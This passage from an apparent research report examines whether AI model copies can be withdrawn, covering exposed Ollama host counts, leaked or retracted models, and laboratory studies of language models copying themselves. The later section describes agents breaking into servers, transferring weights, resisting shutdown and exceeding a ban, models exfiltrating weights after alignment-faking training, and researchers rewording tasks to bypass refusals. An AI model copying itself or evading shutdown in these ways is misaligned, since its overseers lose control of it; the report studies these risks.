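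The 2.5 percent is therefore best read as the rate at which hosts stop being visible. People probably stop running models more slowly than that, and may delete them more slowly still. No scan has measured deletion. In principle one could, because an exposed Ollama server lists its stored models, and researchers could track which models disappear from the lists of hosts that stay visible. SentinelLABS published only the average length of the list, which rose from three models in March to four by the last months of 2025. Either people were adding models faster than they removed them, or hosts with longer lists were replacing those with shorter ones.

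A reachable host may also have no model running. Ollama keeps separate lists of the models on disk and those loaded in memory. *EU's exposed AI infrastructure*, a newsletter post from April 2026, reports a check of 254 hosts in nine European Union countries at different times of day and night. Between 8 and 12 percent had a model loaded, and the rest had models ready to load when a request came in. If that share held worldwide, about 2,000 of the 21,100 hosts counted in September 2025 would have had a model in memory at any moment. At three or four models per host, all 21,100 together would have stored between 60,000 and 85,000 copies.

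SentinelLABS's figures suggest somewhat heavier use. It describes 5,000 capable hosts that were online 87 percent of the time and ran an average of 1.8 models each. Some of the other lasting hosts may be machines their owners have forgotten.

### Why other scans give other numbers

Several groups have counted Ollama hosts with other tools, mostly search engines that index internet-connected machines. In September 2025, Cisco found 1,139 hosts through one of these, Shodan. *EU's exposed AI infrastructure* reports that the same query returned more than 25,000 in April 2026. Better indexing seems to explain nearly all of this 22-fold increase, although the post argues that it cannot. Censys had already counted about 21,100 hosts online in the same month that Cisco found 1,139.

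*Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild* (Hou, Han and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger number, 155,423 Ollama services in April 2025. The count came from FOFA, a Chinese search engine of the same kind. Durumeric and colleagues, who work for Censys and so have an interest in the comparison, had tested FOFA's records the year before. They estimated that 65 percent were unique and only 20 percent were still accurate. If the same rates apply to Ollama, about 20,000 of the 155,423 were real and online.

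The most recent count is also the lowest since Cisco's. *Offene Ollama-Server tragen oft fremde Spuren* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the security company Rapid7 found 7,675 open Ollama servers on 10 November 2026. Germany had the most, ahead of China and the United States.

| Count by | Date | Source of the data | Ollama hosts or services |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hou and colleagues | April 2025 | FOFA | 155,423 |
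| Cisco | September 2025 | Shodan | 1,139 |
| Censys | September 2025 | Own scan | 21,100, or 10,600 without suspected decoys |
| *EU's exposed AI infrastructure* | April 2026 | Shodan | Over 25,000 |
| Rapid7 | November 2026 | Own scan | 7,675 |

These figures do not form a reliable trend. The fall from 25,000 to 7,675 could mean that owners closed their servers, but Rapid7's stricter definition or narrower search could explain it just as easily. Most of the evidence is consistent with 10,000 to 25,000 exposed hosts on a given day since 2025, but it does not show whether the number is rising.

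Censys tracks a broader category, AI-related software. It found 44 kinds at 267,915 addresses in July 2026, up 63 percent in nine months, according to *The internet's attack surface moves at very different speeds* (Pogorelec, 2026). But 113,926 of those addresses ran n8n, which connects AI systems to other programs and does not itself contain a model. An earlier preview by Censys (2026) put the July total at over 294,000, about a tenth higher, even though it covered one fewer kind of software.

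### What a scan cannot reach

These scans count only hosts where someone has opened Ollama to the internet, by choice or by mistake. They miss people who keep the default setting, companies whose servers sit behind a firewall, and almost all laptops and phones that run models for their owners. The scans must therefore miss most running instances, though nobody knows whether they miss 90 percent or 99.9 percent.

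Scans that look only for Ollama miss models run with other software. Ollama made up about half of the 320,102 services that Hou and colleagues found across 15 tools. The rest included 6,077 servers running vLLM and 4,234 running llama.cpp, but also general programming tools, such as Jupyter notebooks, that may not be running a model.

Scans can miss even exposed Ollama servers. Over a quarter of the ones Censys found were not on the program's usual port, and Durumeric and colleagues estimate that Censys sees 62 percent of services across all ports. Scans also concentrate on IPv4, because the newer IPv6 system has too many addresses to scan them all. *Revisiting and Expanding the IPv6 Periphery* (2026) confirmed only one exposed Ollama server on IPv6, but it studied routers and similar equipment, where few people would run a model.

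The 40-day estimate applies only to exposed hosts, and hidden instances may last for longer or shorter periods. A company that depends on a model behind its firewall might run it for years, while someone trying one on a laptop might stop after an evening.

### Could anyone turn it off?

SentinelLABS concludes that the spread of these hosts across networks and countries makes them "impossible to 'turn off' through centralized action". The 175,108 hosts were on 4,032 separately run networks. A cloud company can suspend a customer's server, but SentinelLABS notes that nobody has an equivalent way to shut down a computer in a private home. Finding the owner is often difficult too. Pogorelec describes the same problem with industrial control equipment, about 70 percent of which is on consumer and mobile networks, where public registration records list the internet provider rather than the person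 or firm running the machine.

The same study also gives evidence that central action could take many of these copies offline. About a third of the hosts were with the largest cloud companies. The lasting hosts, which account for three quarters of the observations, behave more like cloud servers than home computers, so a limited number of hosting companies could probably shut down much of what is online on a typical day. China and the United States together had about half of all hosts. Internet providers could also block Ollama's usual port, which just under three quarters of the hosts in Censys's filtered count used.

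Exposure can fall quickly without any such campaign. On 7 April 2026, Censys counted 85,478 public control panels for OpenClaw, a program for running AI agents. Its October report put the number at just over 54,000 (Sabin, 2026, *Companies are building with AI — and exposing new security risks*). Some owners may have put their panels behind a password or firewall and kept using them.

SentinelLABS is right that no single company or government could reach every host. Its data do not support the stronger claim that central action would achieve little, at least against the hosts that scans can find. But blocking a port or an address only cuts a machine off from outside users, and its owner still has the weights. A cloud company that closes an account can delete the copy on its own servers, but not one that the customer has saved elsewhere.

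## Leaked and withdrawn models: what happened to the copies

Developers have tried several times to take back model weights that were already public. Meta tried after its language model LLaMA leaked in March 2023, and Microsoft tried with the language model WizardLM-2 in April 2024 and with part of VibeVoice, a speech generator, in September 2025. These attempts are natural experiments in stopping a model's spread, because the developer withdrew the model or began trying to remove copies on a known date, and anyone could then look for the copies that remained.

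| Model | Weights became public | Developer acted | Time between | Who had copies by then | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 3 March 2023 | 20 March 2023 (notice to GitHub) | 17 days | Approved researchers and anyone who had used the torrents | Torrents and private copies |
| WizardLM-2, two of three sizes | 15 April 2024 | Within hours | Hours | Early downloaders | Re-uploads, an entry in Ollama's library, a commercial host |
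| VibeVoice, larger version | 26 August 2025 | 4 September 2025 | 9 days | Users of two hubs | Re-uploads and restored code |

### A leak and a takedown notice

From 24 February 2023, Meta offered LLaMA, in four sizes from 7 billion to 65 billion weights, only to researchers who applied and accepted a noncommercial licence. A week later, someone posted a BitTorrent link to the whole package on the message board 4chan, according to *Runaway LLaMA*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. CyberScoop soon found several torrents in circulation, and someone had proposed adding a link to one on Meta's GitHub page.

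BitTorrent sharing is the clearest known case of a model spreading directly from one holder to another. Users supply one another, so supply grows with the number of people who want the model, and the developer has no central host to complain to.

Users also put the model on GitHub and Hugging Face, where Meta could request its removal. In its notice to GitHub, Meta (2023) asked for the removal of llama-dl, a tool for downloading the weights, and added that most of the project's "forks" (copies made by other users) also infringed its rights. GitHub records which projects are forks of which, so it could apply the notice to all 403 projects in the network. But most of these were copies of the download tool rather than the weights, and GitHub had no power over the torrents or over files on people's disks.

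We can't learn much from LLaMA about how long a forbidden model stays in circulation. In July 2023, Meta released a successor, Llama 2, to almost anyone who wanted it, and after that few people had a reason to look for the leaked version.

### What happened after Microsoft's withdrawals

WizardLM-2 came from a Microsoft research team based in Beijing. WizardLM's *Introducing WizardLM-2* described three sizes. The smallest (7B) and the largest (8x22B, with 141 billion weights) were already online under the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows redistribution, and the team promised a 70B version "in the coming days". Microsoft withdrew the weights a few hours later. According to teiss' *Microsoft pulls WizardLM-2 AI model due to missed toxicity testing*, the developers said they had forgotten a toxicity test that Microsoft required, and promised to run it and publish the models again.

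Several people had downloaded the files by then and uploaded them again, 404 Media reported in *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test*. One of them, a user called alpindale, had put the 8x22B back on Hugging Face by 16 April, when xzuyn (2024), in *Replace links with ones from Wayback Machine*, suggested a correction to its page.

Ollama, the program that the internet scans looked for, downloads models from the company's own library, which had an entry for WizardLM-2. An archived copy of the entry from 18 January 2025 shows 308,300 downloads (Ollama calls them "pulls"), and by 14 March the total was 357,200. The increase works out to about 890 a day, nine to eleven months after Microsoft withdrew the model. If the entry went up in mid-April 2024, downloads had averaged about 1,100 a day until January, so the daily rate had fallen by only about a fifth.

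Pulls, like Hugging Face's downloads, don't measure how many people used the model. That number could be far below 357,200, and the number of copies still on disks in March 2025 could be even lower. The pulls do show that anyone who wanted the model could get it with one command. It had also become easier to run, because the library offered a version of the 8x22B compressed to 52 GB, whereas the original would take up about 282 GB at 16 bits per weight.

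In July 2026, alpindale's re-upload of the withdrawn model, *WizardLM 2 8x22B*, still had 9,808 downloads in a month. Featherless, a company that runs open models for paying customers, also still offered the model in 2026 (*WizardLM 2 8x22B*, 2024).

One person with a copy and an account on a model hub is enough to put a withdrawn model back into circulation. After Microsoft's page, the original source, was removed, a re-uploader and Ollama became the new sources, and most later users downloaded the model from them in the ordinary way.

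Microsoft's change of mind did stop the 70B version, the only one it had not yet uploaded. In the Hugging Face thread *winner winner chicken dinner*, a user hoped that Microsoft would add "the 70B model they missed in the first run", and Ollama's entry still listed it as "coming soon" in March 2025.

VibeVoice is a Microsoft model that reads out a script in up to four voices and can imitate a speaker from a short recording. The project's page, *VibeVoice* (2025), dates the release to 25 August, and the larger version's weights followed a day later. In early September Microsoft removed that version and the code, explaining that people had used the tool "in ways inconsistent with the stated intent". It left the weights of a smaller version online.

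A backup was ready on the day of the deletion. *VibeVoice* (2025), a package on the Python software site PyPI, contains code that its uploader had saved about two days earlier. The uploader had also put the weights back on Hugging Face. (The package's notes date the deletion to 4 September, while Microsoft's log dates it to 5 September.) Someone else took the weights from ModelScope, the Chinese hub, where they were also available under Microsoft's name, and posted them as *VibeVoice 7B*.

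By 2026 a user could get the larger version and working code from AEmotion Studio's *VibeVoice*, a mirror of the whole model family. The files take up 17.6 GB, but the studio's software compresses the model as it loads, so it needs only about 8 GB of memory. Microsoft had said that the project would stay disabled until it was confident that out-of-scope use was "no longer possible", but deleting its own copy could not make such use impossible.

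Microsoft was more careful with a later speech model, VibeVoice-Realtime, which it released in December 2025 with a fixed set of voices. According to AEmotion Studio, the company has not published the component that would let users add new voices. Like the 70B version of WizardLM-2, that component has no published copies to recall.

At least two more Microsoft image generators, both under the permissive MIT licence, disappeared from Hugging Face in 2026. One was Lens, which The Decoder covered at its release. After the removal, SceneWorks rebuilt it as *Lens (base)* from files that another organisation, Comfy-Org, had repackaged for the image program ComfyUI. Comfy-Org's version had 23,064 downloads in one month. It included two of the three Lens versions, and a copy of the third is on a separate page, *Lens Base Diffusers*.

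The other was Mage-Flow, released on 22 July 2026 according to ComfyUI Wiki's *Mage-Flow* (2026). A user had archived it by about 30 July, before Microsoft took it down. M-vdBerg's *Mage-Flow* describes this mirror as unmodified. It holds one of the family's six versions. The other five may well exist elsewhere, but in both cases the main version is easy to find, while the availability of the minor ones depends on whether somebody happened to save them.

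### A closed model switched off

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two closed models built on the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small number of partners for defensive cybersecurity. Three days later the US government ordered the company to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees (the section on laws covers the legal basis). The order arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern time, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company disabled both models for every customer that day because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time.

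Once Anthropic and the few large cloud companies that offered the models stopped answering requests, no customer could use them, because nobody outside those companies had the weights to keep or re-upload. The shutdown was also reversible, because Anthropic had disabled access without destroying anything. The government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day, after 19 days offline.

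The shutdown removed the models but not necessarily the ability that had worried the government. The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and made it find software vulnerabilities. Anthropic wrote in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, including Kimi K2.7 from Moonshot AI, which publishes its models' weights. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this finding, but if it is right, shutting down a closed model does little to remove abilities that downloaded models also have.

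The withdrawal hurt customers, most of whom had nothing to do with the dispute. Anthropic said Fable 5 was deployed to "hundreds of millions of people", and they lost access without notice. When the service returned, a new filter blocked the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases but also flagged harmless coding requests more often, and the system passed blocked requests to an older model. McCann (2026), in *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos*, warned companies not to expect business as usual.

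Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) argue in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* that the episode also taught users abroad to distrust American services and look for open models instead. They point out that the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the next day and promoted it as a model any enterprise could download and run on its own hardware. Z.ai must have trained the model well before the order, so the shutdown could have affected at most the timing and advertising of the release. The lesson for customers still seems sound, because no such order could switch off a copy of GLM-5.2 that a company had stored itself.

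Permanent shutdowns also harm science. *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress* (2026) examined 20,575 papers that used closed models from major providers. For 1,348 of them, about 7 percent, the providers had since shut down every closed model the paper used, so nobody can repeat those experiments through an official service. Researchers who used an open model and kept the file do not have this problem.

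### How typical are the surviving copies?

We know about LLaMA, WizardLM-2 and VibeVoice largely because copies survived, so these cases don't show that withdrawal never works. 404 Media wrote about WizardLM-2 because it was "everywhere", and this report includes the Lens and Mage-Flow removals because someone who had the files posted them with an explanation. If nobody had kept a copy of a withdrawn model, there would be no mirror of it and probably no article about it.

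Models regularly disappear from Hugging Face. *Towards Semantic Versioning of Open Pre-trained Language Model Releases on Hugging Face* (2024) reports that 95 of 52,227 models became inaccessible during the study because their owners had deleted or renamed them. The same share of today's three million models, about 0.2 percent, would be more than 5,000. Nobody seems to have checked how many such models still exist elsewhere.

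Many withdrawn models probably never reappear, because too few people downloaded them. Suppose one downloader in a thousand keeps the files, notices the removal and is willing to upload them again. If *n* people have downloaded the model and they act independently, the chance that at least one of them re-uploads it is 1 − 0.999ⁿ. This is over 99 percent for 5,000 downloaders, 18 percent for 200 and 1 percent for 10. The one-in-a-thousand rate is invented, but any small rate gives the same pattern. Famous models almost always come back, but most models on the hub have fewer than 200 downloads in their lifetime.

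In May 2025 Civitai, a site for sharing image models, banned models that imitate real people, citing pressure from payment companies and new laws, according to 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*. Many of these models were used to make sexual images of women without their consent. Most were adapters, which are small and easy to store. The ban is the best real test of what happens to copies of withdrawn models because it covered a whole category, popular or not, and because researchers had listed the models before Civitai deleted them.

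One of these lists came from Wagner and Cetinic (2025), in *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI*. They gave a journalist a spreadsheet of the deleted models, with a fingerprint for each (a code calculated from the file's contents), and the journalist searched for copies. At least 50,000 models had been removed from Civitai, and the search found over 5,000 of them on Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. So roughly nine in ten had not turned up there two months after the ban, even though Civitai had announced the ban before deleting the files, hundreds of people had joined a group to save them, and someone had written software to move them in batches.

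The true share that survived is certainly higher than one in ten, because the archivists gave their uploads meaningless names, so the search could find only those listed in their own index, and they may also have stored files elsewhere. Other groups on Hugging Face also keep deleted models available. One collection, Machine Learning Backup's *Deleted content that was scraped and backed up*, holds the work of former creators, some of whom willingly provided their files.

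The ban made many celebrity models hard for newcomers to find, but it is much less likely to have taken them away from people who were already using them. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) counted over 34,000 of these models on Civitai at the end of 2024, with almost 15 million downloads between them, or more than 400 each on average. A few popular models must account for much of that total, but a model with hundreds of downloads probably remains on several private disks, whether or not anybody offers it in public.

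Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* found that much of the material in the 5,000 re-uploads came from just a few accounts. When Transformer's reporters sent Hugging Face the addresses of the models they had found, the company removed some, left others, and did not ban the accounts. It could probably have removed most of the collection by closing those accounts, at least until the archivists opened new ones.

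In June 2022, Hugging Face disabled access to GPT-4chan, a language model trained on posts from 4chan, because of its potential for abuse. The Gradient reported that people had already downloaded it more than 1,400 times and that several offered copies elsewhere. A year later, in a forum thread titled *1 years aniversay since model blocked*, users were still asking one another for the files. One had found a torrent but could not get the model to run, and another posted a link to a copy that needed more memory than a free online service provided. The model was still available, but using it took patience and some skill, which fits the *International AI Safety Report*'s view that delisting mainly stops casual users.

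Microsoft's withdrawals were also weak tests because the company does not seem to have asked anyone to take the copies down. Its licences allowed people to share them. M-vdBerg offers to delete the Mage-Flow mirror if a rights holder asks, and the person who uploaded *VibeVoice 7B* invites a formal complaint from anyone who thinks the licence does not permit the upload. We don't know how many of these pages would stay up if Microsoft's lawyers asked for their removal. Meta did send letters about LLaMA, whose licence was restrictive, but it sent them to websites and not to the people who had the files on their disks.

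If someone did find a well-known model whose copies had become scarce, the withdrawal might have had no effect. People might have deleted the model to save space after better ones appeared. If hosts had instead removed every re-upload, the case would show that they can keep a model away from new users for as long as they keep looking for copies. Neither finding would mean that the last copy was gone, because almost everyone who had the files would have to delete them, and no developer has ever had a way to check that.

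Researchers could at least measure how scarce public copies of a withdrawn model become without waiting for a scandal. They would record the fingerprint of every model on a hub at regular intervals, then search other accounts and sites for the models that disappear, much as 404 Media did with those removed from Civitai. The search would overstate how much a withdrawal had removed, because it would miss copies on private disks and quantized copies, whose fingerprints differ from the original's. But it would cover obscure models as well as famous ones.

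## Laboratory tests of models that copy themselves

In every case so far, including the re-uploads of WizardLM-2, a person did the copying. In self-copying, a running instance of the model does it instead. The model acts as an agent, which means it is connected to software that carries out the commands it writes. Several groups have tested this since 2025. Models can now copy themselves in laboratories where researchers have removed most of the obstacles, and they succeed much more often than they did a year earlier. Little is known about how such copies would fare outside a laboratory.

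### What counts as a copy

Copying a weights file to another computer takes one command and produces a stored copy. Starting an instance there is harder, because the agent has to install the right software, fit the model to the hardware and get the model to answer prompts. To start an instance that can repeat the process, the agent must also copy its own software and instructions to the new computer.

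A complete self-copy has the same weights, software and instructions as the original, keeps running if the original stops, and can make another copy, all without a person doing any of the steps. Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, define it similarly, as a "running, separated copy" with the same functions as the original. Their trials ended once the copy answered, so they did not test whether the copy could make another. The benchmark *SOCK* (2025) defines several levels of replication and persistence.

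The experiments below all involve copying existing weights or software. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) uses "replication" differently, requiring a model to write the code and training material for a new model, which can differ from its parent. Copying a file produces an exact duplicate, so natural selection has no variation to work on.

### When researchers provide the machine

The UK AI Security Institute's RepliBench, published in April 2025, has 20 families of tasks in four areas: obtaining resources, getting hold of model weights, installing a model on new hardware and keeping it there. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then a leading Anthropic model, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of the 20 families. This is a fairly low standard, since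 a 7 percent chance of success on each attempt is enough to meet it if the attempts are independent. RepliBench also scores each skill separately, and an agent that completed each of four stages half the time would complete all four in only one run out of sixteen.

Pan and colleagues, at Fudan University in Shanghai, had tested the whole sequence a month earlier. They connected 32 open-weight models, ranging from 1.7 billion to 123 billion weights, to the same agent software and told each one to replicate itself in a container, a sealed-off part of a computer that behaves like a separate machine. They supplied the login details, a GPU with 80 GB of memory, basic software, the model's weights and scripts for starting it. To make the task less mechanical, they left some necessary packages off the list of software to install.

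Each model had ten trials, with a limit of two hours for models above 30 billion weights and 40 minutes for the rest. A trial counted as a success if the model and its agent software were running in the new container and answered a greeting. Eleven of the 32 models succeeded at least once. The best two, Mistral-Large-Instruct-2411 and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, each succeeded in seven trials, and a Qwen model with 14 billion weights, small enough for a good home computer, succeeded in three. Some of the other 21 models may also have been capable of copying themselves, since a model that succeeds a fifth of the time would still fail all ten trials about 11 percent of the time.

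In *Dive into the Agent Matrix*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory tested whether models would copy themselves without being told to. They put each model in charge of a service on a cluster, a group of servers whose management software can start another instance on command. They gave each of 21 models ten trials per test, counting a few models twice because they ran them with and without step-by-step reasoning.

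In the first test, each model had to restore normal service after requests piled up. Eighteen of the 21 models started at least one new instance in at least one trial, and ten did so in every trial. A human engineer would probably have started new instances too, so the researchers also counted the trials in which a model started more than the task required. Qwen2.5-72B did this in all of its trials, and Claude Sonnet 4 did it in none.

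In the second test, an automatic process kept shutting down instances of the service, and the model had to keep it available. This time, Claude Sonnet 4 started too many instances in nine trials out of ten. Seven of the 21 models, in at least one trial each, set up a separate service that the process would not shut down. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did this most often, in seven trials out of ten. Among open-weight models, DeepSeek-V3 did it most often, in five.

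This is weaker evidence of self-copying than it may seem. The models could start an instance with one command to the cluster software, so they skipped most of the installation work that Pan and colleagues' test required. The closed models also copied only their agent software, which kept sending requests to the developer's servers, so Anthropic could have stopped all of Claude's "escaped" copies by closing an account.

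Zhang and colleagues then repeated the first test with some of the models, but forbade them to use the cluster's resources. OpenAI's o4-mini made copies in two trials out of ten, down from nine. When the researchers also told it that failure would lead to shutdown, the number rose to three. They see this as a sign that self-preservation can override a rule, but the increase was only one trial. Their figures for Claude Sonnet 4 are more worrying, because it started an average of two instances per trial despite the ban, although the accompanying discussion describes the Claude models as having stopped.

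The laboratory has published these experiments more than once. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) reported the first test. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) reported the second in a new edition of that work, with the same figures as Zhang and colleagues. The three publications are therefore one body of evidence. All the models tested date from 2024 and 2025.

### When the model has to take over the machine

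Air and colleagues, at Palisade Research, set a harder task. The agent had to break into a new machine, transfer a model's weights and agent software to it, and start the model there. The researchers supplied the target's address, suitable GPUs and general-purpose agent software. Each target had a single deliberate weakness and no further defences. A run counted as a success if the new instance answered requests. Each copy took 30 to 60 minutes.

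| Model | Runs | Refusals | Working copies | Success rate without refusals | Success rate in all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | 124 | 77 | 9 | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 26 | 1 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 31 | 0 | 4 | 13% | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 59 | 11 | 16 | 33% | 27% |
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 36 | 0 | 2 | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 43 | 6 | 6 | 16% | 14% |
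| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 40 | 4 | 29 | 81% | 73% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 50 | 3 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 (November 2025) | 127 | 42 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 82 | 46 | 12 | 33% | 15% |

Air and colleagues leave refusals out of their headline rates. This is reasonable for open models, since anyone with a copy can train the refusals away. The researchers also often got round refusals by describing the task differently.

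The main difficulties came after the break-in, at least with targets this easy. GPT-5 took full control of the machine in 45 of the 47 runs in which it did not refuse, and copied the weights in 20, but it never got the model to work. Opus 4 took control every time and produced two working copies. Most of the progress since then has been in installing and running the model, which people who set up open models at home also find fiddly.

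The 2025 results no longer show what current models can do. Opus's success rate rose from 6 to 81 percent in nine months, on a harder task than the one for which Pan and colleagues reported 70 percent. Anthropic has since released models stronger than Opus 4.6, including Fable 5. The ranking of the open models is less certain. Qwen3.5-122B scored lower than the much smaller Qwen3.6-27B, but the two used different agent programs. In half of the runs where the larger model had taken control, it failed to launch the second agent meant to do the copying.

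Air and colleagues also tested whether the copies could make copies. They saved a successful copy made by Qwen3.5-122B and ran it repeatedly against a new target. It produced a working copy in 10 of 114 runs, or 9 percent. Copies from the next generation succeeded in 6 of the 94 runs in which the model did not refuse, or 6 percent. Combined with the 19 percent success rate for the first step, these rates imply that an agent with one attempt at each step has about a one in a thousand chance of completing all three. An agent that could retry after a failure would succeed more often.

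They then ran a chain without restarting anything from saved copies. They rented four machines from cloud companies in Canada, the United States, Finland and India, and gave Qwen3.6-27B one instruction on the first machine. It copied itself to the second machine, the new instance copied itself to the third, and that one copied itself to the fourth. The researchers stopped the experiment after these three copies, which took 2 hours and 41 minutes, or about 54 minutes each. They had set up each machine in advance so that the agent could find the next one.

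This is the only experiment here that clearly produced complete self-copies, and it produced only one chain of them. If Qwen3.6-27B succeeded one time in three at every step, it would succeed three times in a row in about one of 27 attempts. The experiment shows that an open model can copy itself but does not measure how often it would.

In October 2026, Anthropic's researchers moved the test to cheap household electronics. Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, found that GLM-5.2 and stronger models could complete the process in simplified tests. Saxton (2026), in *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*, reports that GLM-5.2 reached all eight simulated Android devices in four of five trials. In the fifth it reached seven, according to *Claude团队又搞事* (2026), a Chinese news report from 华尔街见闻. GLM-5.2 installed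 a different model on the devices, one with 8 billion weights.

The researchers had removed some security steps (Deccan Chronicle, *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns*, 2026) and described the results as an upper bound. Saxton also quotes them as saying, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator". Models with 30 billion weights or fewer could do many of the individual steps but made mistakes when combining them. Zhou and Freeman expect such models to match GLM-5.2's performance by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate.

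In these tests, copies could inherit notes as well as weights. When one generation passed its notes on solving installation problems to the next, the installation success rate rose from 45 percent to as much as 84 percent, 华尔街见闻 reports. Later copies could therefore spread more reliably than earlier ones even if their weights were identical.

The table compares the tests by what they required.

| Test | How the agent got the new machine | What it copied | What counted as success | Trials | Best result |
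|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RepliBench | Depended on the task | Depended on the task | Passing separate tasks | Up to 10 attempts per task | Better than even odds on 15 of 20 task families |
| Pan and colleagues | Researchers gave it access | Its own weights and agent software | The copy answered a greeting | 10 per model | 70% |
| Zhang and colleagues, shutdown test | Cluster software provided it | Its own weights and software, or software only for closed models | A separate service was running | 10 per model | 70% closed, 50% open |
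| Air and colleagues, single copies | It broke in | Qwen weights and agent software | The copy answered requests | 25 to 85 per model without refusals | 33% for a model copying itself, 81% for one copying Qwen |
| Air and colleagues, four machines | It broke in | Its own weights, software and instructions | Each copy made the next | One reported chain | Three copies in a row |
| Zhou and Freeman | It took over devices with reduced security | A model with 8 billion weights | The model was on all eight devices | 5 | 4 of 5 |

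### What open weights change

A closed model such as Claude Opus 4.6 would have to steal its own weights before it could copy itself, so Air and colleagues had it install Qwen3.5-122B instead. The 81 percent figure applies only to the first generation, because Qwen would have to make any further copies and was much less capable of doing so.

Pan and colleagues tested only open models, whose instances can get their weights without stealing them. The weights may already be on the disk of the machine running the model, and if not, the agent can download them. In a minority of successful runs, Air and colleagues' agents downloaded Qwen's weights from Hugging Face instead of sending them from the first machine, although nobody had suggested it. Such a download looks like routine traffic because ordinary users get the weights from the same source.

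Removing the model from Hugging Face would only stop agents from downloading the weights there. In most successful runs, the agent copied the weights directly from one machine to the next, and the new instance needed neither Hugging Face nor the original machine afterwards.

### Whether a model would do it unasked

Pan and colleagues told their models to replicate in the main test, and Air and colleagues wrote the instruction that each copy passed to the next, so neither test shows that a model would copy itself without being told to. Air and colleagues report that the UK AI Security Institute saw no spontaneous attempts at replication in its evaluations, even though success rates on its replication tests rose from 5 percent in 2023 to 60 percent in 2025.

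Researchers have induced models to copy themselves in special circumstances. In an experiment cited by Air and colleagues, Greenblatt and colleagues trained Claude 3 Opus on documents describing plans to retrain it to comply with harmful requests. When given an opportunity, the model copied out its weights in 35 to 80 percent of trials, compared with 0.5 percent without the documents. Pan and colleagues describe a model that copied itself to another server after learning that an upgrade would shut it down. But they had asked it to "maintain the system's persistent operation" during the upgrade, which comes close to asking for a copy.

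A model does not need a motive to spread if a person instructs it to, and people have released self-spreading programs, known as worms, for decades. A model's lack of motive therefore offers some protection against accidental spread, but very little against someone who deliberately starts a chain of copies.

### What a laboratory leaves out

The researchers paid for the hardware in all these experiments. Air and colleagues put the rent for the GPU that Qwen3.6-27B used at $1 to $2 an hour, or roughly $720 to $1,440 for a 30-day month. To keep running on rented machines, an agent would have to earn or steal that much for each instance. RepliBench includes tasks on obtaining resources, but it does not test whether a copy can keep covering its costs.

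An agent that breaks into other people's machines doesn't have to rent servers, but it must find suitable ones. Air and colleagues gave their agent the address of a server that had the right GPUs and was easy to break into. They think finding such servers on the internet is probably the main bottleneck, but they did not test this.

Household devices are far more numerous, but they are slow. Zhou and Freeman connected 15 Android TV boxes, which cost about $55 each, and installed a model with 26 billion weights across them. It ran at 0.39 tokens per second. At that speed, an agent that needed to write 50,000 tokens to copy itself would take about 36 hours, which fits their estimate that such a population would take days to double. According to 华尔街见闻, they also calculated that two million such devices, about the peak size of a real network of hijacked devices called Kimwolf, would match only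 about 40 H100s.

The tests also had no defenders, whereas real companies use firewalls and monitoring software. Air and colleagues' targets exposed the login details of the servers they ran on, which few web applications do. The researchers point out that companies take a median of ten days to detect an intrusion, while a copy takes less than an hour. The comparison is fair, but it leaves out how conspicuous a model is. A model moves many gigabytes of data and keeps an expensive GPU busy, and the person paying for that GPU may well notice within ten days.

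We also don't know how long the copies would last. Pan and colleagues ended each replication trial within two hours, and Air and colleagues' longest chain ran for less than three hours. In another case, Pan and colleagues told a model to prevent its own shutdown, and it set up a program that restarted it whenever someone stopped the process. This would not protect the model if the owner wiped the disk or unplugged the machine. The internet scans suggest that an exposed Ollama host stays visible for an average of about 40 days, but most of those hosts presumably belong to people who chose to run a model. An owner who found a model they had not installed would have good reason to delete it.

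The experiments measured how long each copy takes and how often copying succeeds under favourable conditions, but not how quickly copies are lost. Without that loss rate, nobody can calculate whether the copies that models make of themselves would multiply or die out.

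## Models of copying by people

Outside laboratories, people have made nearly all the known copies of open models. A model can spread from a central source, such as Hugging Face, or between holders, who pass it on or prompt others to take it. Admirers of a popular model often say it has gone viral, a term that fits spread between holders much better than spread from a central source. Either process can put a model on a million computers within weeks. If the developer withdraws the model, deleting its web page ends spread from that page but doesn't stop people from sharing the files they have.

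People who hold a copy of a model spread it both by recommending it and by passing on the file. A colleague who follows a user's recommendation will probably download the model from the hub. Deleting the model's page there would block that copy, but not one that the user handed over on a portable drive.

### The shape of the tree

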